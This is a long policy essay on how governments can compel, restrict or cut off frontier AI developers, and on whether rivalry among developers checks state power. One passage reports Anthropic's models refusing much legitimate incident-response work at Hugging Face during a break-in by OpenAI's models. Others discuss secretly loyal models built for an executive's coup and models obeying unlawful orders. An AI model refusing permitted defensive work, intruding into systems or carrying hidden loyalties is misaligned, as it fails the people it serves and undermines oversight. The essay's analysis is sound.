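Britain could try to stop Google from obeying. The Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 lets ministers forbid businesses in Britain to comply with foreign trade controls that damage British interests. They used it in 1982, when President Reagan tried to block equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline by extending US export controls to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and licensees. Britain told John Brown Engineering and three other companies to ignore the controls. The United States then cut John Brown off from American oil and gas technology, but Reagan lifted the pipeline controls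 that November.

John Brown could defy the US government because it was building the turbines in Scotland. But Google staff in California could probably cut off the London researchers' access, and a British order to the London staff wouldn't restore it.

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can also give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, which requires the company to be able to carry out future surveillance warrants, if necessary by removing encryption it has applied. A senior judge must approve the notice, and the company may not reveal it without permission. The Act defines an operator so broadly that the term probably covers a company that offers a chatbot in Britain, though no AI developer is publicly known to have received a notice.

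#### The Apple encryption dispute

In January 2025 the Home Office reportedly gave Apple a notice demanding access to encrypted iCloud backups, including those of users outside Britain. Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection feature encrypts these backups so that even Apple can't read them. In February Apple withdrew the feature from British users instead of building a way around it. It also challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. The government wanted to keep the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in April.

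American officials objected because the notice could have exposed Americans' data. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, said Britain had agreed to drop the demand. But the Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had sent Apple a new notice in September, limited to British users' data. Apple said it still couldn't offer the feature to new users in Britain.

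A similar notice could require Google to keep the ability to copy a British user's conversations with Gemini. It would be a poor way to make DeepMind retrain a model, because notices exist to support warrants. DeepMind answers to two governments and mostly has to satisfy both. The second government may occasionally help a company resist the first, as the US government helped Apple, but it is likely to do so mainly to protect its own citizens.

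### Moving an American developer abroad

No American frontier developer is known to have tried to leave the country. One that did would have to move at least four things:

| What has to move | What could stop or slow the move | What the developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | an is-informed letter requiring an export licence | send them to an allied country before a letter arrives |
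| Staff | limits on Americans helping foreign military intelligence or weapons projects; deemed-export licences for foreign staff | hire people who resign and emigrate |
| The company and its contracts | review of foreign takeovers; tax rules; officials' consent to transfer federal contracts | set up a new company abroad |
| Computing power | export licences for chips; allocation orders to cloud companies | rent from foreign data centres |

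The weights are the easiest thing to move because they are only a file. The Commerce Department's control list has no entry for them, so a developer could probably send them to France without a licence. Commerce could require one within hours if it learned of the plan, and its legal case would be stronger than it was in June.

American employees are generally free to emigrate, whereas Chinese officials can stop a researcher from leaving. The US government has some control over what Americans do abroad. In October 2022 it barred them from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence, and some American engineers at Chinese chip companies left their jobs. But the export control statute allows such limits only on work related to certain areas, such as weapons and foreign military intelligence. Ordinary work for an AI company in Paris wouldn't obviously qualify.

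Moving the company itself would be slower. A federal committee can block a sale to a foreign buyer on national security grounds, though it may have no jurisdiction if Americans still own most of the new foreign parent. US tax law usually treats such a parent as American if the old shareholders own at least 80% of it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it had to satisfy California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who said the company had committed to staying in the state.

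Computing power is the hardest part of relocating. *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI, now SpaceXAI, $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity through 2029. A company that short of computing power at home would be unlikely to find enough in Europe, where the cluster that trained Large 4 draws 10 megawatts.

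In the 1990s, US export rules restricted strong encryption. RSA Data Security avoided them in 1999 by opening an Australian subsidiary with local programmers who had written their own encryption software, so it didn't need to export the American version. A small team could write encryption software, but an AI developer that followed RSA's example would have to train a new frontier model abroad, which is what Mistral has been trying to do since 2023.

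Shamir suggests that Europe could build data centres for American developers to make Washington more reluctant to cut Europeans off. A reader objects in a comment under his article that the June order also covered foreign staff inside American labs, so the government can control the company wherever its servers are. The objection also applies to relocation, because a developer that moved to Paris would probably still have American managers, investors and customers. China used similar ties to undo Meta's purchase of Manus after Manus had moved to Singapore.

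### What a state can do about published weights

A developer can't recall published weights, because people in other countries may already have downloaded, renamed, altered and shared them. To remove every copy, the state would have to persuade every other government to search its citizens' computers.

Mistral offers customers Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own platform, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*. Beijing could order Z.ai to stop publishing models, but that order wouldn't bind Mistral. US officials have faced a similar limit with Moonshot's Kimi K3. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that on 22 July 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Sanctions could stop Americans from doing business with Moonshot but couldn't remove the copies of K3 that people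 abroad already had. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington "debated a ban and declined it".

#### The gap with closed models

A state can still stop its developers from publishing newer models, and a published model falls behind as the frontier moves. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it was published on 4 November. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, but it was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

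The gap is wider in cybersecurity, the area that worried officials in June. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models in October. The UK's AI Security Institute had put the gap for open models at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

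These figures probably understate a government's advantage, because they compare only released models. As Raschka points out, labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A government that could make a developer hand over an unreleased model might be much further ahead of anyone relying on published weights.

#### Hosting and computing power

A state's control over data centres also limits who can run a published model on its territory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even a copy compressed to four bits per parameter takes up about 1.4 terabytes. Holding that in memory would take at least five Nvidia B300 chips, which have 288 gigabytes each. A bank or a university can afford those chips, but most people would have to use somebody else's data centre.

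Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights, is also run by an American company. If the US government ordered it to remove a model, people outside the US could still get copies from one another or from ModelScope, Alibaba's similar site, but many ordinary users might not bother.

### How allies and customers reacted to the June shutdown

European politicians reacted angrily when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Shamir reports that Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands also called for more independence in AI. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, argued instead that Europe was better off without the models because their safeguards were inadequate.

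Three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called for European computing power that doesn't go only to American companies, and for an effort to recruit engineers from abroad. The council's full note compared the US government's vision of digital sovereignty to China's. The Decoder reported that European researchers agreed the order was a warning but disagreed about how to respond. One of them, Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, argued that digital sovereignty doesn't require self-sufficiency.

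Businesses were alarmed too. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, said that "almost nobody took seriously" the idea that the US government could cut off access (Birchall, 2026, *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*). EGDF, a group representing European game developers, complained that studios had to adapt overnight after losing tools they used for prototypes and translation.

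Suppliers moved quickly to win these customers. The day after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own model, built on Qwen. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the Japanese lab Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free from the risk of export controls. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged its customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate".

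There is much less evidence that customers switched. Stock told Nolan that business continuity was the top request from Mistral's customers in regulated industries, but he was selling an alternative. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. But that rise began long before June, and lower prices explain at least some of it. In a survey that Birchall cites, 43% of organisations said cost and performance mattered more than sovereignty when they decided where to run AI.

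Shamir thought the short-term harm to Europe was small, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was still available and good enough for most work. Europeans therefore relied mainly on another American developer's model for protection in June.

Governments have been slower to respond. The European Commission proposed laws to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and attract €120 billion of investment in chips by 2035. DigiconAsia expected negotiations over the laws to take 18 to 24 months. Shamir recommends that US allies also use their existing leverage, since the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply essential parts of the chip industry. This might deter Washington from cutting off its allies, but only if they were willing to hurt their own companies.

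### Protection for foreigners and for citizens

A rival developer abroad is most useful to people outside the state that gives the order. If the US government cut foreigners off from every American model, a German manufacturer could run Large 4 or Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers. It would lose some capability, probably a few months' worth at first, but it could keep working. These models also weaken the threat of a cutoff, because a government gains less by withholding something foreigners can nearly replace.

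Americans could get some of the same benefit. In July, Hugging Face's staff were responding to a break-in by OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models refused much of the work, so the staff turned to an open model from Z.ai. But the best foreign models are Chinese, and the US government already has rules for excluding technology from countries it considers adversaries. In 2024 the Commerce Department used these rules to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. The rules wouldn't cover the French company Mistral, but its models are weaker.

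Foreign models offer even less protection to Americans worried about how their own government uses AI. If officials made every American developer help with domestic surveillance, Mistral could refuse, but a person in Ohio would still be surveilled and would have to rely on American courts, elections and journalists. A German could switch to another supplier but can't vote in American elections, and the Constitution gives foreigners abroad little protection.

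People in China have fewer options for using foreign chatbots or published weights. A foreign developer can't lawfully offer a chatbot to the Chinese public without the regulator's approval, and the authorities block ChatGPT and Hugging Face. Someone with the right hardware can run DeepSeek's published weights privately, but the Ministry of State Security can run them too.

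## Does one state's power defeat competition as a check?

Foreign models do little for people whose own government is giving the orders. Those people need something at home that can restrain it, and rivalry between domestic developers is one candidate. The case against relying on that rivalry is short:

1. Rivals check whoever controls advanced AI only if some of them can act differently from what the controller wants.
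2. One state can lawfully bind every frontier developer in its territory.
3. Developers under the same binding order act alike.
4. So competition among those developers does not check that state.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to find fault with at least one of them.

### Whether rivals have to act differently

One objection is that competition mainly helps developers restrain each other, since a chief executive can misuse AI too. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes an executive who has his company's AI systems build a new generation that is secretly loyal to him. Outsiders would struggle to detect this if his company were far ahead of everyone able to audit it, so having rivals of similar skill would help. This is a good reason to want several developers, but it doesn't affect the argument above, which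 is only about the state.

A more serious objection is that rival developers can restrain a government without disobeying it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would happen if Western countries merged their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most mental work. With several projects, more people have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. The government would also probably be less closely involved with each of several projects than with a single one, because its attention is limited and there is only one president.

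Exposing wrongdoing is also a way of acting differently, though, and a gag order can forbid it, as Yahoo found. The point about attention is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone disobeying, but it matters more for some orders than others. Sending a one-page letter to five companies takes hardly more effort than sending it to one, while supervising five companies' research every day would take much more effort than supervising one's.

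### Whether one state can bind them all

No American statute clearly lets the government demand everything it might want from a developer. Rozenshtein's analysis of the Defense Production Act suggests that it could probably get priority access to an existing service from all five American developers, but would have a much harder time making them retrain their models. (This objection carries less weight in China, where companies have little prospect of stopping a security agency in court.)

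The reply is that a government can combine several limited powers. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that ownership matters less than who holds a model, who may use it and who decides on its release. It describes "soft nationalization", in which companies stay private while the government's control grows in stages:

- Visibility: developers report on their models and computing clusters, and officials test the models.
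- Conditional permission: officials restrict some releases, decide who counts as a trusted user and limit the publication of weights.
- Operational integration: developers build classified systems, depend on defence contracts and give the government priority on their capacity.

The essay predicts an outright takeover only if these measures fail or a crisis occurs. It lists four things that could push the US government further: a model with plainly dangerous abilities, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough.

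This fits the events of 2026 fairly well. Officials were already testing models before release, and that summer they reportedly approved lists of trusted partners. But the essay appeared while these events were still unfolding, and they could still lead Congress to set firm limits instead. A government could also become a part-owner of the labs. According to The Cairo Review, President Trump showed interest in public stakes in the leading labs in early June, and his administration had already taken one in the chipmaker Intel.

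The word "lawfully" also leaves out orders that no statute allows, which a government bent on misusing AI might give. The second premise would then be false, but competition would still not be a check if every company obeyed. The order would fail only if a judge blocked it or the people who had to carry it out refused.

### Whether companies under the same order act alike

Companies have responded differently to similar demands. In 2006 the Justice Department wanted search records to help defend an online child-protection law. *Cooperation or Resistance?* (2018), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review on technology companies and surveillance, recounts that Google refused to comply with the department's subpoena and in the end handed over only part of what the government wanted. Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL complied with similar subpoenas without objecting. Google's refusal helped its own users,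 but the government still got records from three of Google's largest competitors.

What a company can hand over also depends on how it builds its products. Microsoft stored emails in data centres near its customers, so it knew which emails were in Ireland when it fought a US warrant for them. Google and Facebook moved data around the world so much that they would have found it hard to follow a rule based on where data was stored. An AI developer that deletes conversations after a day will have less to hand over than one that keeps them for years.

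Forcing a lab to obey also doesn't guarantee good work. jhallard's newsletter essay *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* raises the problem of tacit knowledge, the know-how that researchers have but haven't written down. The Cairo Review attributes Beijing's preference for steering its AI companies, rather than taking them over, to this problem. Beijing could take over a lab more easily than Washington could, but a lab that lost its best researchers might fall behind even if the state gave it plenty of computing power.

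How much a developer's reliance on its staff protects it depends on the order. Withdrawing a model takes no special skill and copying its weights takes little, but building something new takes skilled people who are willing to do it well. It may take fewer of them each year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that AI models were already writing most of the code at major AI companies.

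### One willing supplier, or all of them

A state that wants a service needs only one willing supplier. If the Pentagon wants a model to sort surveillance footage and OpenAI agrees, Anthropic's refusal matters little, provided OpenAI's model is good enough. More competitors give the state more companies to ask. They also make refusal less attractive, because each company knows a competitor may take the contract, as several did after Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms.

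According to leaked documents cited in *Cooperation or Resistance?*, AT&T became an eager partner of the NSA within days of the September 2001 attacks, and through that one company the agency got access to an enormous amount of internet traffic. The programme had no clear legal basis until 2008, when Congress authorised it and gave the companies involved immunity for what they had already done.

A state that wants to deny a capability to everyone else needs all the suppliers to obey. If officials want nobody to have a model that is very good at finding software flaws, a single developer can defeat them by continuing to sell one. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent its letter only to Anthropic, so customers could still use OpenAI's models.

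If each of five developers independently refuses a government request half the time, all five refuse about 3.1% of the time (0.5⁵), and at least one complies the other 96.9% of the time. The chance that all five comply is also about 3.1%.

Now suppose the government issues a binding order, and the courts uphold it with probability 0.8. If they do, all five developers comply. If they don't, each developer decides for itself as before. The chance that all five comply is now 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.031), or about 81%. The same sums for a country with a single developer show what the other four add:

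| | One developer | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| Request: at least one complies | 50% | 96.9% |
| Request: all comply | 50% | 3.1% |
| Binding order: at least one complies | 90% | 99.4% |
| Binding order: all comply | 90% | 81% |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows how often a real developer would refuse or how a court would rule. But they show why the two aims need separate answers. When the state can only ask, having five developers nearly doubles its chance of getting a service but almost eliminates its chance of denying a capability to everyone. A binding order restores most of the state's power to deny that capability.

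Assuming that developers decide independently overstates how well competition checks the state's power. Developers watch each other and worry about the same officials, so they would often refuse or comply together. If they always did, five developers would be no more of a check than one.

The assumption that one ruling settles the matter for every developer favors the state. Developers sell different products on different terms, and an injunction generally protects only the company that sued for it. If the government had to win separately against each developer, with the same 0.8 chance each time, each would comply with probability 0.9, and all five would comply 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The real figure would probably be between 59% and 81%, because judges often follow earlier rulings.

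Neither calculation applies when a government demands one person's conversations. Only the company that stores them can hand them over, so competition protects that person only if he chose a company that resists.

### What several companies can still add

Even companies that eventually obey can make a government justify its demands in court. Rozenshtein's *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018) describes three ways that companies standing between the government and people's data, such as Apple, Google and Facebook, resist surveillance. They insist on formal procedures and go to court instead of cooperating voluntarily, design products that make surveillance harder, and rally legislators and the public.

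When companies do this, judges and members of Congress learn more about what officials are doing and have more chances to stop it. Users can rarely do the same, because they often don't know that the government has asked for their data and may struggle to show a court that they have a right to sue. A developer has the knowledge, the money and usually the right to sue. With five developers rather than one, it is more likely that at least one will sue and that one will find an argument the others missed.

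But companies tend to resist when it suits their business. Apple had complied with at least 70 orders under the All Writs Act before its refusals in 2016, when it was using encryption to help sell iPhones. Western Union gave US intelligence agencies copies of international cables during the Second World War and for 30 years afterwards. It stopped when Congress exposed the arrangement, then began cooperating informally again after September 2001. *Cooperation or Resistance?* quotes Rozenshtein's own warning that people shouldn't rely on such companies to make surveillance policy more democratic, partly because the companies' views are often "idiosyncratic".

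Several companies are also harder to take over quickly than one. Officials who wanted control of all five American developers would have to deal with five sets of executives, security systems and employees. If a government project had already absorbed the five, officials might be able to take control just by appointing a new director.

Forethought tentatively concludes that merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but stresses how uncertain this is. One project would reduce racing between Western companies and might be harder to steal from, though it might also attract more determined thieves. The government could build in some competition by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, but Forethought points out that officials could abandon this arrangement more easily than a company can ignore its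 competitors.

Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't say whether the government should create a central project, but suggests ways to make one safer. Technical staff could complain anonymously, through a representative, to a dissent channel that had to resolve their complaints. Congress would also create an expert board that could reject major decisions, such as training a new model. The project would then have some of the disagreement that separate companies produce without anyone planning it, but only while its leaders respected these measures.

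Keeping the companies separate also carries risks. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a harmful and lasting outcome, such as a stable authoritarian regime, as high under a US national project and medium if private companies continue much as they do now. But they rate the risk of people misusing AI as low under a national project and high with private companies, and the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, but they help explain why people worried about tyranny might disagree with people worried about terrorism over whether to merge the projects.

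The companies may also be less independent than they look, because several rely on the same few cloud providers. The Cairo Review suggests these providers could become unofficial regulators, given reports that Amazon alerted officials to the problem with Fable 5.

### Staff who refuse and models that obey

When a government gives a company an order, employees have to carry it out, and any of them might refuse or tell a journalist. Suppose an order to retrain a model needs 20 engineers at each company, and each engineer has an independent 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one does is 64% if one company receives the order and 99.4% if five do.

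If AI does most of the retraining and each company needs only two engineers, those chances fall to about 10% and 40%. These figures are also illustrative and assume that engineers decide independently. Having several companies still helps in this example, but automation removes much of the benefit.

Even dictators have needed soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders, and those people's reluctance to do something illegal or cruel has often limited what a leader could do. Forethought worries that a leader who could replace them with AI systems loyal only to him would no longer need their cooperation. Amodei similarly argues that a fully automated drone army might follow unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to resist.

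*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) discusses whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons can leave humans any room to disobey. It suggests that countries might be wise to insist that even their adversaries keep humans in control of their armed forces.

Developers could train models to refuse unlawful orders. Forethought recommends rules that make AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and it wants armies to buy from several suppliers. Competition could help here, because the same mistake or hidden loyalty is less likely to be present in all of five developers' models than in one developer's.

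A model's refusal is easier to remove than a person's, because whoever controls the model's training can change how it behaves. Copies of a model also tend to behave alike, so replacing a thousand soldiers with a thousand copies could replace many separate decisions with one. If the government could lawfully order every developer to remove a safeguard, five different models might soon all lack it.

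It's also hard to say when a model should refuse. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may disagree about what the law requires, and many people wouldn't trust an AI system to decide between them. Amodei suggests that courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, should oversee autonomous weapons, perhaps by giving judges or a legal review panel an off switch. He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. Both ideas rely on law and divided government to restrain a leader, so they could work even in a country with only one developer.

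### Whether companies should be able to refuse

Thayer objects to a supplier's "private veto" over lawful military operations because a company that can resist a bad government can also resist a good one. He wants the officials who answer to the public to set the terms of war, but he agrees with Judge Lin that national security should not put officials beyond the reach of judges.

Rozenshtein sees the same problem in surveillance. In *Surveillance Intermediaries* he argues that companies strengthen democratic control when they inform the public and bring cases to court, but weaken it when they redesign their products so that the government can't use its lawful powers. A product manager at Apple has a weak claim to block a power that Congress has debated and the courts have approved.

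The concern is even greater if AI is dangerous. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. It would fail if one capable developer could carry on. Anyone who wants governments to have the power to stop a catastrophic model therefore has to accept some orders that no developer can escape. This is probably the best reason not to want competition as a complete check on the state.

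*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published on Schneier on Security in August 2026, proposes turning both companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail financially. Much would depend on the form of that control, because a laboratory that answered to Congress, published its work and had an independent board would be very different from one whose director the president could dismiss at will.

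Dean Ball, a Republican who used to advise the Trump administration on AI, worries more about the government. According to Gizmodo's *‘Corporate Murder’*, he saw the Pentagon's attempt to cut Anthropic off from other businesses as part of the "death rattle of the old republic".

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because winning an election lets a government use its legal powers but doesn't entitle officials to punish a company by any means available. A published order under a clear statute, which a judge can review, has a good claim to override a company's wishes, and a much stronger one than an official's private threat.

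Thayer's argument is most convincing for orders that support military operations abroad, where elected leaders have to answer for the results. It is less convincing for domestic surveillance, because a government that watches its critics can weaken the opposition that is supposed to hold it to account.

### Amodei's proposal for a power to block models

Amodei thinks that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI. In the essay he published on 10 June 2026, he proposed regulating frontier models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. The main elements are:

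- An independent assessor tests powerful models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of control, and for automated research that could speed up the other three.
- The government can block or reverse a release if the assessment shows unacceptable risk in one of those areas.
- Safeguards protect developers from political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.
- Developers protect their model weights and promptly report serious incidents.

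The assessor could be a government agency or one of several private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's accompanying framework sets the computing threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that the evaluator in that plan could not block a release.

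Amodei's proposal would let the government deny releases by any developer above the threshold, so a company that obeyed wouldn't lose customers to a domestic rival that ignored the same risk. The proposal wouldn't let officials demand a service or order a developer to remove safeguards. But they might still get such things informally by offering to approve a release in return, so the protections against arbitrary decisions would matter a great deal, and Amodei's essay doesn't spell them out.

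The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic arrived two days later. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* discussed the two events together. Rozenshtein thought that Amodei presumably did not have in mind an order that lacked clear standards and was based on disputed facts. He concluded that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress will have to write the standards and the procedure.

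Many critics suspected Amodei's motives. On the day the essay came out, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Anthropic Armageddon*, made roughly that accusation, and its headline said that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition".

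Anthropic has an interest here, as do its largest rivals. By July, Sam Altman was proposing a US-led international forum that would certify companies and countries, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to deal with such a system, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. A computing threshold would exempt most small companies, but not one trying to reach the frontier. If the rules left only two or three developers, fewer companies could sue the government and fewer employees could expose it.

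Other critics doubt that blocking models would achieve much. Lyons (2026) argued in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, that mandatory vetting would do little for security and would harm innovation and competition. He was writing about an approval process the White House was reportedly considering, but his objection also applies to Amodei's essay, published a month later.

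Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restricting access gives a few companies and agencies more power and can become a way for officials to discipline companies that displease them. It cites an estimate that open models are six to nine months behind the frontier, so a block would gain only months. It recommends putting the effort into repairing vulnerable software instead, though it accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first Mythos model.

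A delay of a few months could be valuable against hacking if people used it to fix the software flaws a new model can find. It would help less against biological weapons, where Amodei himself expects attackers to have a strong advantage over defenders. A short delay is therefore easier to justify for hacking.

The independent assessor is the main protection in Amodei's plan against a government blocking a model for political reasons. But the government would either run the assessor itself or decide which organisations could do the job. Developers would need some assurance that officials couldn't replace an assessor just because they disliked its findings.
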